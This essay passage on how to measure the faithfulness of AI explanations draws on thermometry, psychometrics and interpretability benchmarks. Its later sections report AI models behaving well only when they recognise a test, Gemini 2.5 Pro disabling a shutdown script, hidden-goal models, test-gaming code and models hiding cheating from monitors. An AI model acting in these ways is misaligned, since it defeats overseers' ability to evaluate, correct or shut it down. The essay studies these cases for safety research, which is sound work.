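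It is harder to see how the use of a circuit would decide which metric is right. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-2 completes a sentence, and they had no legal requirement or customer need that settled whether the backup heads belonged in the answer. People who study circuits also usually want to know how the network produced its output, not just which outputs it produces, so the disagreement about what an explanation should capture returns.

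Unlike a rationale, a chain of thought consists of sentences that make definite claims. The sentence "84 divided by 3 is 28" makes a claim about arithmetic, but whether the text is also a report of how the model reached its answer depends on how someone reads it. A pupil can use it as a worked solution, for which the right test is whether each step is valid. A company checking a hiring model needs to know whether the text mentions everything that influenced the decision, so it might change the applicant's sex, see whether the decision changes, and look for any mention of sex in the reasoning. A third reader may want to know whether the model relied on the written steps, and could alter one to see whether the answer changes. A single text can pass the first of these tests and fail the other two. The use therefore helps considerably to determine the metric here, perhaps more than it did for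 the loan.

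## The view that metrics and concepts can be corrected together

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define a good explanation before they measure anything, and Shanklin and colleagues want them to justify an explanation's claims by how people will use it. Physicists, however, built thermometers and argued about them for generations while disagreeing about what heat was, and their theories improved partly because the thermometers did. Metrics for explanations might improve the same way. On this view, a rough metric and a rough idea of faithfulness are enough to start, as long as researchers keep using each to find faults in the other.

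### Thermometers before temperature

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a circular problem in the history of thermometers. A liquid thermometer shows only how far a liquid has expanded, so its maker needs a rule for converting expansion into temperature. Checking that rule requires known temperatures, which take a thermometer to measure. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. A table in NYU's lecture notes on the book shows that it mattered in practice. The thermometers in the table all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but they disagree in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. A researcher whose two metrics disagree about an explanation is in a similar position, with no independent measure of faithfulness to check them against.

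Jean-André De Luc tried to break the circle in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40 on his scale, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, and mercury came closest of all the liquids he tried. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler, and settling the disagreement would have required a thermometer everyone trusted.

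In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a test called comparability. He assumed that, whatever temperature is, a thing has only one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Regnault then filled two air thermometers to different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees between 0 and about 340. He had found out which instrument to trust at high temperatures using hardly any theory of heat.

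That didn't prove the air thermometer was right. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, Regnault could always have varied something else, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough. Although his own results had discredited mercury thermometers, he also used them inside his air apparatus to correct for the air in its thin tubes. The tubes held so little air that the error was negligible.

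Chang calls the wider pattern *epistemic iteration*. Researchers start from knowledge they have reason to doubt, use it to build something better, and then use the result to correct the starting point. For example, people first sorted things into hot and cold by touch. They accepted early instruments because these roughly agreed with touch, and later used the instruments to correct judgments made by touch. In the NYU notes, Chang compares this to wearing scratched glasses, through which he can still see well enough to find the scratches.

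The concept of temperature changed along the way, from a crude ordering of sensations to a quantity on a numerical scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the questions "what is this quantity?" and "what counts as measuring it?" can't be answered separately, but researchers can refine their answers to both together. If physicists had waited for a correct theory of heat before building thermometers, they would have lacked the measurements they needed to test one. Researchers may be able to refine the concept of faithfulness and its metrics together in the same way. Running their metrics on GPT-2 and finding backup heads helped Wang and colleagues see that a circuit needs completeness as well as faithfulness.

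### When there is no criterion to check against

Psychologists who test for traits such as anxiety have the same problem as researchers who measure faithfulness. Neither group has an independent measure to check its scores against, whereas entrance exam scores can be compared with later degree results. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an alternative, in which the psychologist works out what should happen if the test measures anxiety. For example, scores might rise before surgery, and they should match those from other anxiety tests. If a prediction fails, either the test or the psychologist's idea of anxiety may be at fault, and further studies are needed to find out which.

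In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a second requirement, that measures of one trait should agree with each other but not with measures of different traits. Suppose a psychologist measures anxiety and sociability, each with a questionnaire and observers' ratings. If the anxiety questionnaire correlates at 0.7 with the sociability questionnaire but at only 0.2 with the observers' ratings of anxiety, it is probably measuring how people fill in questionnaires.

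Deletion could do the same to explanation metrics. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both computed by running the model on text with words deleted, so they may correlate only because both are affected by the deletion. Agreement between comprehensiveness and a test that deletes nothing, such as the share of planted words an attribution finds, would be better evidence. Under the second requirement, a supposed faithfulness metric is suspect if it correlates closely with plausibility, or if it rises whenever someone pads the rationale with words the model ignores.

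The method hasn't always worked well in psychology. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova objects that psychologists who measure happiness often avoid theorizing about it, which turns validation into a narrow technical exercise. The same objection would apply to checking correlations between metrics without an account of what faithfulness should predict.

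None of these people was writing about AI. The argument that measurement can begin before anyone understands its target comes from the philosophy of measurement, and the two requirements about agreement come from psychology. Applying them to explanations extends their original use, but Chang might welcome that, since Chang and Barwich (2015) claim in *Sensory Measurements* that epistemic iteration applies to all measurement, including tests of smell. Interpretability researchers have made a more practical contribution by developing a way to test metrics on cases where they think they know the answer.

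### Diagnosticity

A thermometer maker could at least check that an instrument read higher in boiling water than in ice. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) noticed that six metrics contradicted each other, and looked for a similar check on them in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. For one film review, LIME's attribution ranked last out of four by sufficiency but first by another metric, the share of top-ranked words that must be deleted before the model's decision changes.

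They defined the *diagnosticity* of a metric as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

diagnosticity = P(metric prefers u, given that u is more faithful than v)

A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that picks at random and never gives a tie has a diagnosticity of 0.5. To estimate diagnosticity, a researcher needs pairs in which one explanation is more faithful than the other. Chan and colleagues saw this as a paradox, because they had started by asking how to measure faithfulness. They settled for pairs in which one explanation was very likely to be more faithful. An attribution method such as LIME produced one explanation in each pair. They made the other by giving every word a random number between 0 and 1, without using the model.

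A few wrong labels do limited harm. If the chance that a pair is labelled the wrong way round is at most ε, then

|measured diagnosticity − true diagnosticity| ≤ ε

because the mislabelled pairs can't shift the result by more than their share of the total. With ε at 5%, a measured 75% means a true value between 70% and 80%. The proof doesn't say what ε is, though. Chan and colleagues presume that it is small.

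They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news articles) and two kinds of network. The table gives diagnosticity averaged over the datasets. The CNN is an older and simpler network than BERT.

| Metric | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does confidence rise in step as words are added, least important first?) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
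| Correlation between each word's number and the effect of deleting it | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words deleted before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Does deleting the top word flip the decision? | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The 8.1% in the last row is far below the 50% expected by chance, mostly because of ties. Deleting one word rarely changes a decision, so both explanations usually score zero, and the calculation counts a tie as a failure. The metric is too coarse to distinguish most explanations, but the low figure doesn't mean that it ranks worse explanations higher.

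On these results, Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also took little compute. But the test was easy. Researchers usually want to choose between LIME and a gradient method, not between LIME and random numbers, and a metric that can make the second distinction may still be unable to make the first. Even on these easy pairs, comprehensiveness failed to identify the expected winner about a quarter of the time.

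The pairs are also somewhat circular. One of the attribution methods deletes a word and records how far the model's confidence falls, which is exactly the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale. If deletion misrepresents the model, the method and the metric are wrong in the same way, and the metric is rated higher for agreeing with the method. Chan and colleagues proposed, as future work, using simple, transparent models whose faithful explanations can be derived directly.

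### A harder test for explanations in words

Random numbers can serve as a bad attribution when testing a metric, but random words can't serve as a bad explanation because they are nonsense. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create a better comparison by editing facts stored in language models. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second, and the reverse is true of "Rihanna is a lawyer." Both explanations are fluent, support the same answer and are equally false about the real Rihanna, so a metric can't identify the faithful one by rewarding whichever sounds better.

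Three other tasks work similarly. In one, the model counts the fruits in a list after an edit makes it classify a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, so the total stays the same. Another uses analogies between cities and countries, and the third uses questions that take several steps to answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

For four of the metrics, researchers alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, replacing it with dots or paraphrasing it. If the model relies on its reasoning, the first three changes should affect its answer and a paraphrase should not. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer. The counterfactual test inserts a word into the question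 and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions it. The table gives diagnosticity for three of the tasks, with Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
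| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual test | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Only paraphrasing scored above 0.50 for every task and model. Its best score was 0.609, and in three of the eight cases its margin over 0.50 could be due to chance. On fact-checking, replacing the reasoning with dots did very well for Qwen but much worse than chance for Gemma.

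The scores near zero come from ties again. A yes-or-no metric that assigns its two values at random with equal probability scores the right explanation higher only a quarter of the time, because the two explanations tie in half the cases. A baseline of 0.50 is therefore too strict for the last two rows. Zaman and Srivastava also scored the dots metric both ways on Qwen's fact-checking questions. It got 0.824 when it recorded how far the model's confidence moved, and 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Graded scores did better in every such comparison they made. This is a small correction to the metric, and it did not require redefining faithfulness.

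The benchmark also needed checking. If an edit has worked, the edited model should predict the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies, perhaps because facts such as the capital of France are too well established in the models to edit reliably. A metric's low score on the analogies may therefore be due to wrong labels in the benchmark, so the table leaves them out. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar problem in psychological testing, where a failed prediction can come from a flaw in the test or in the theory behind it.

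In these main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by stating the new fact in its prompt. They also tried a method that changes the model's weights, and report that the two sets of scores correlate strongly, at 0.91 for fact-checking. But that correlation depends on two metrics that score almost zero under both methods. The other six fact-checking scores correlate at about −0.4. When the weights are changed instead of the prompt, the score for the metric that replaces the reasoning with dots falls from 0.824 to 0.459, and only CC-SHAP for explanations after the answer stays above 0.50. This is a poor result by Regnault's standard, because two versions of the same test, differing only in how the experimenter implanted a fact, give different results about which metrics work.

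### Revising the concept as well

The cases so far changed only the metrics, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) also revises the concept. It examines a popular test that adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to the hinted answer and its chain of thought never mentions the hint, the test classifies the chain as unfaithful. On three small models, it classified at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful.

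Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on the chains that the hint test had marked unfaithful. One was the dots metric, in a version that their benchmark work had suggested was more reliable. The other makes the model unlearn single steps of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. Many of the chains passed. In many settings more than 20% passed the dots metric, and in one setting 60% did. Zaman and Srivastava concluded that the hint test fails to distinguish chains that misreport what the model did from chains that report part of it correctly and leave out the rest. They want to call only the first kind "unfaithful".

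A concept that people revise whenever a result is unwelcome can't be tested, but this revision led to a prediction that could have failed. If chains of thought omit the hint only because they are selective, the model should sometimes mention it when answering the same question repeatedly. Gemma had a probability of nearly 0.9 of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an answer, extra attempts hardly raised the probability of a mention. The new distinction therefore fits only some of the evidence. It also doesn't help an auditor, who sees a single chain of thought and can't tell from it whether the model would have mentioned the hint in another attempt.

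### Circuits that score well and answer badly

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the metrics that researchers use to choose between circuits. Researchers can replace the signals from outside a circuit with zeros or averages, both of which Wang and colleagues tried, or with signals recorded while the model processed a different prompt.

Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from including more of the network. To judge which was better, they ran both on 100 held-out prompts, with signals from other prompts as the replacements, and counted how often each gave the same answer as the intact model. In one task, which asks for a year later than the one given, they counted valid answers instead. They then computed three faithfulness metrics on a separate set of 100 prompts. The main one, KL divergence, measures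 how far the circuit's probabilities for the possible outputs are from the full model's. The other two measure how strongly the circuit favours correct answers over incorrect ones. A metric misranks a pair if it gives the better score to the circuit that did worse on the held-out prompts.

One pool contained circuits that four automatic search methods had found in pretrained language models, and it gave 15,948 comparisons, counting each pair once for every kind of replacement. In 1,354 of them (8.5%), all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher, and in 144 of those the loss was at least five percentage points. Agreement among the metrics is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three are calculated from the same runs of the same altered network. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns about measurements that share a bias in this way.

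Geng and colleagues suspect that the misrankings come from replacing signals, which puts a circuit in conditions that never occur in normal use. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored random selections of the original signals, trying up to 50 selections per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. With up to 50 attempts, some corrections could be due to chance, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking.

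Which circuit counts as "worse" can also depend on the metric. Suppose the full model gives answer X a probability of 51% and answer Y 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 90% and 10%. The first nearly matches the model's probabilities but chooses the other answer, while the second chooses the same answer with far too much confidence. The first scores better on KL divergence and the second scores better on matching answers, though both metrics are working as intended. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. So an unknown part of the 1,354 may reflect disagreement about what a good circuit should preserve.

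That can't explain all of Geng and colleagues' results. They also used partly artificial models whose builders supply the true circuit. On one such task, they compared the true circuit, which matched the full model's answers 99.9% of the time, with altered versions. With zeros as replacements, KL divergence scored the worse circuit as better in 71.7% of comparisons, and these errors lost 61 percentage points on average. With signals from other prompts as replacements, that happened in 1.1% of comparisons. The answer key also uses signals from other prompts, which favors that kind of replacement, but the builders' knowledge of the true circuit supports the same conclusion. Almost any idea of faithfulness would count a preference for a damaged circuit as an error, and anyone can correct it by not using zeros.

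### How much a known case presupposes

One could object that all these tests rely on an unstated definition. Chan and colleagues assume that a faithful explanation depends on the model when they say that an attribution method beats random numbers. Zaman and Srivastava assume that it states the fact the model relied on, and Geng and colleagues assume that it preserves the model's answers. If Haufe and colleagues are right that someone must define the target before measuring it, these researchers have done so implicitly.

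On this view, researchers need much less than an agreed definition to identify a bad metric, and thermometry is the precedent. People knew that boiling water is hotter than ice long before they could say what "hotter" meant, and any account of temperature that denied it would have been wrong. Similarly, people who disagree about the definition of faithfulness can agree that an explanation naming a planted word is better than one naming a word the model ignores. They can then test metrics against a list of such cases.

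This reply answers the demand for a complete definition, but clear cases don't resolve the questions that researchers dispute. A planted word can't settle whether "superb" is a good rationale when "moving" would have been enough without it, because that question stays open even when the experimenter knows exactly how the model works. Known cases can show that zeros are a bad replacement for removed words, but they can't show whether to use sufficiency or comprehensiveness, because the two metrics test different claims.

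The other difficulty is that results from artificial models may not carry over to real ones. Szablewski and colleagues found that the way an experimenter plants a behaviour affects how easily interpretability tools detect it. For circuits found by search methods, KL divergence misranked 8.7% of pairs in the partly artificial models and 18.0% in the pretrained ones when the replacements were signals from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, it misranked 28.9% and 41.2%. The tasks and circuits also differed, so the gap may not be due to the type of model, but a metric that passes on artificial models may well do worse on the models people want explained.

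### What convergence would look like

Regnault's test carries over most directly. A metric should give the same ranking when the researcher changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed or the prompts that supply replacement signals. Many current metrics would have trouble passing this test. Hase and colleagues found that LIME and Anchors swapped ranks after a training change meant only to make edited text familiar to the model. Even a metric that counted the letters in a rationale would pass, because it would give identical results in every laboratory, so researchers also need the known cases and Campbell and Fiske's second requirement to rule out metrics that consistently measure the wrong thing.

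Corrections that carried over to new cases would be better evidence. Suppose a researcher adjusts a metric because it missed planted words, and the adjusted metric then also does better on edited facts and on models with a known circuit, though the researcher used neither to adjust it. That would be hard to explain unless the metric had come closer to something these cases share. The pairs of explanations being compared would also have to get harder to tell apart, until they were as close as the ones researchers need to choose between.

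The corrections should also get smaller over time. Chang's example is Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture but found that the vessel's temperature affected the result. Chang suggests starting with a vessel at the halfway temperature, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating, so that the error shrinks each time. The NYU notes compare this kind of process to Newton's method for solving equations, which can also fail to converge if the first guess is bad. Explanation metrics haven't converged. The benchmarks of 2022, 2025 and 2026 tested different metrics on different kinds of explanation, so they don't yet form a series of corrections to one instrument.

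Repeated correction may not converge on a single number. Chang allows that Regnault's test could have left several types of thermometer, each self-consistent but in disagreement with the others. That would have been alarming for temperature, because a body is supposed to have only one. *Measurement in Science* discusses concepts such as poverty, which some philosophers consider too varied for any single scale, and *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardized while that of quality of life cannot. If faithfulness is more like poverty than temperature, repeated correction could still succeed by splitting it into several quantities, each with a metric that passes its own tests. Zaman and Srivastava's separation of misreporting from omission would then be a first step, and researchers who reported a gain would have to say which quantity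 had improved.

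## The view that practical results should replace explanation metrics

The researchers discussed so far would all keep explanation metrics, but they disagree about how to choose or repair them. Others would rather measure what people achieve with an explanation. If an engineer uses one to fix a model, or a doctor uses one to catch a wrong diagnosis, the benefit is real whatever "faithfulness" turns out to mean.

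This idea is older than most of the metrics. In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim warned that researchers without clear criteria might favour methods that appeal to intuition over methods with practical value (summarised in Orgad, Barez and colleagues, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, 2026). Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a test called forward simulation. As Jacovi and Goldberg describe it, people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and try to predict the model's output.

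### Picking a task that bears on the goal

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They want the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) to go well. Each project needs a "North Star", a stepping stone towards that aim, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Because the models that matter most don't exist yet, the team measures progress on a *proxy task* it can run today, such as suppressing this behaviour in one current model. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they are moving towards the North Star.

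The team adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with disappointing results. These autoencoders break a network's activity down into features. A standard metric measures how much worse the network performs when its activity is replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. New designs improved the score, but a perfect reconstruction seemed unattainable, and the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant for anyone who wanted to use the features.

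The team got clearer results from practical tasks than from metrics. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly proved false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models unlearn things. They did help researchers find things they hadn't known to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. The team cut back its work on autoencoders and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence without the tasks.

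This is awkward for anyone who thinks a precise definition should come first. Reconstruction error has an exact formula and would fit easily into the statistical framework that Méloux and colleagues proposed, but the team did not know how the error related to anything they wanted to achieve.

Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the network's activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and features from autoencoders did no better than this simple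 method.

But the 8% is informative only if subtracting the direction removed the reason the model had behaved well. The subtraction might instead have damaged the model and made it misbehave for unrelated reasons, in which case the test with 0% was the better guide. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. So this task depends on an accurate explanation of why the model behaved well, even though nobody scored one.

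Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. In another case, Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they told the model in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

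That is an easy and sensible way to use a chain of thought without first settling whether it is faithful. It leaves some doubt about the explanation, because a model would also have complied if it were biased toward finishing its work and only an unambiguous order could override that bias.

### What counts as a practical result

Orgad and colleagues try to turn this attitude into a standard for the whole field. They call research on explanations *actionable* if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made and those decisions serve some purpose outside interpretability. Such research varies in how concrete its recommendations are and in how much evidence there is that following them works. A claim like "This could help safety research" scores low on both, while a project that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters scores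 high.

Their criteria depend on what kind of action the explanation is for.

| Purpose | Criterion | What the researcher checks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Comparative utility | Does the method beat simpler ones, such as rewording the prompt or further training? |
| Changing the model | Mechanistic faithfulness | Does altering the named components have the predicted effect? |
| Changing the model | Generalization | Does the finding hold for other inputs and models? |
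| Changing the model | Specificity | Do unrelated behaviours stay the same? |
| Using the model | Task enhancement | Do people make better or faster decisions? |
| Using the model | Understandability | Can the intended audience follow the explanation? |
| Using the model | Reliability | Do similar cases get similar explanations? |
| Governing AI | Policy use | Can regulators or safety teams do something new, or do it more cheaply? |

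They also give researchers a checklist:

1. Define a problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who will act on the findings.
3. Propose a concrete action.
4. Try the action and measure its effects.
5. Use realistic models and data.
6. Apply the criteria in the table.

Suppose a team explains a hospital's X-ray model and finds that it sometimes relies on a label printed on the film. The team might propose that radiologists overrule the model in those cases. The team would then have to let radiologists try this on real scans, count the errors they catch, and show that cropping out the label wouldn't work just as well. A good comprehensiveness score wouldn't replace any of these steps.

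The comparison with simpler methods is probably the most useful item, because researchers often compare explanation methods only with each other. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

However, the table still includes explanation metrics. Mechanistic faithfulness is one of its criteria, and someone has to choose the components, the alterations and the effects that count. The reliability criterion reintroduces the robustness test, which can penalise a faithful explanation, as it would in the example of the scathing film review with a rating added at the end.

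There is also little evidence about what people do with explanations. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers checked those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

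The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for a word such as "user" shortly before a word from a short list that doesn't include "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers by hand. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had evaluated a method with users.

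Their remarks on the 128 papers are more worrying than the percentage. Many of the tests asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation that contained grammatical errors or logical flaws. A yes shows that someone found the explanation convincing, but not that they could use it.

### Claims that could turn out wrong

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want explanations to help developers repair known faults, detect bad reasoning behind good answers, and anticipate failures. They argue that explanations can do this only if they meet scientific standards. A claim about a model should be *falsifiable*, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should also be *reproducible*, so that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on inputs unlike the training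 data, and *predictive*, stating what the model will do in new conditions.

Their example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. Suppose a researcher finds a component that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the component might respond to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would suggest that the system infers sex from profession. Both explanations fit all the existing data, but they predict different results for a female doctor, so a few new sentences could decide between them.

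Lee and colleagues then rate four families of methods: sparse autoencoders, attention, probes and concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, then computes the answer from them. In one study of knee X-rays, diagnoses improved when experts could correct the predicted concepts.

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
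| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. These are judgements, and some are debatable. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes fail when the data change and that probes trained on different datasets can find different directions for the same concept, which makes the "yes" for probes look generous. The first "no" for attention seems too harsh. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a map of important words as a claim that can be tested by deleting those words, so attention is falsifiable if researchers state the claim. They often don't, which is Lee and colleagues' real complaint.

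The three standards do avoid one weakness of the purely practical approach, which is that a method can help with a task for reasons nobody knows. A prediction about new conditions tests the stated reason for its success.

### Detecting behaviour from a chain of thought

Researchers have made a similar change in how they evaluate chains of thought. Faithfulness tests, including the hint experiments, check whether the text reports what influenced the answer. A company whose model writes software may only need to know whether the model cheats, perhaps by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. *Monitorability* is how well a person or another model can detect a specified behaviour like this from the chain of thought.

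To measure how well a monitor detects cheating, a researcher needs runs in which someone has independently established whether the model cheated. Suppose the model cheated in 100 runs out of 1,000, and the monitor flags 90 of those and 18 of the 900 honest ones. The monitor catches 90% of the cheating and raises a false alarm in 2% of honest runs. The researcher has to report both figures, because a monitor that flagged every run would also catch all the cheating.

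A chain of thought can omit most of what influenced the model and still be monitorable, as long as it includes the decision to cheat. Even an accurate and complete chain can be unmonitorable if nobody can follow it. People who disagree about whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful can therefore agree on whether it is monitorable, since they only have to agree on what counts as cheating. Monitorability is the best example of a measure that can guide research without agreement on what an explanation should capture.

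A practical result is clear because it is narrow. A monitor that detects cheating on software tests may miss a model that conceals a security flaw, and a result for one monitor may not hold for a weaker one. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. If a developer trains a model until the monitor stops flagging it, the model may have stopped cheating or may only have stopped writing about it, and the monitor's output would not distinguish the two.

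### A useful explanation that is false

Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a case that challenges the practical view. A system highlights parts of a text as the reasons for its answer, but it chooses random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look sensible and doubt the others, so they do better with the system even though every explanation is false.

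Some invented numbers show how large the benefit could be. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and a user working alone is right 70% of the time, including on the cases the model gets wrong. The user accepts the model's answer when the highlighted words look sensible and otherwise works alone:

accuracy = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.94

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers shouldn't use people's performance to measure faithfulness. Any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

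A pragmatist could accept this, since the user wanted good decisions and got them, but a better reply is that practical tests can reveal the problem. The highlighting works as a warning light, so an actual warning light would also raise accuracy to 94%, without any false claims about words. Orgad and colleagues' first criterion requires this kind of comparison with something simpler, and the highlighting would do no better than the light. Other tasks would also reveal the problem, since a developer could not fix the model's errors by removing the highlighted punctuation.

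The example shows that success on a single task is weak evidence about an explanation, though it doesn't refute the practical view. Pragmatists can avoid being misled only by running the right comparison or trying a second task, and someone has to suspect a problem before choosing either.

The reply also has a limit when conditions change. Suppose the system moves to a new kind of text, where the model is right only half the time and the highlighting no longer tracks its errors. It still shows content words in 80% of cases, so the user still accepts those answers:

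accuracy = 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.54

The user would now do better alone, but the explanations would not show that anything had changed. A warning light would fail in the same way. An accurate account of which words the model relied on might at least have shown that those words were specific to the old texts.

Joshi and colleagues make this objection to Nanda and colleagues in general terms. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other accounts of the model's internals that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They cite practical successes that didn't last. Edits to facts in language models disappeared when someone paraphrased the question, and directions that steer a model's behaviour became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

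Nanda and colleagues tell researchers to look for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace a proxy that stops tracking the goal. This advice is good when researchers can observe the divergence. But Nanda and colleagues chose proxies because they can't study future models, so they may discover a divergence only when it matters. On the other hand, no researcher can list every rival account of a large network, and Joshi and colleagues' demand would stop most work if people applied it strictly. Using several dissimilar proxy tasks that would fail for different reasons is probably the best anyone can do at present.

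### Understanding without an immediate use

This worry about changing conditions is one of the main arguments for trying to understand networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares fixes that work for unknown reasons to switching a program's settings on and off until it runs again. Someone who knows why a fix works has a better idea of which changes would break it. Gao also thinks understanding helps most when different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, as when a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

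Unlike Nanda and colleagues, Gao supports using explanation metrics to guide research. Gao argues that although the metrics have flaws, every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest ones, so researchers have much room to improve before the flaws matter most. Gao's evidence is a set of circuits with about six attention channels and neurons each. The GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues found for behaviour of roughly similar complexity had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models that researchers trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

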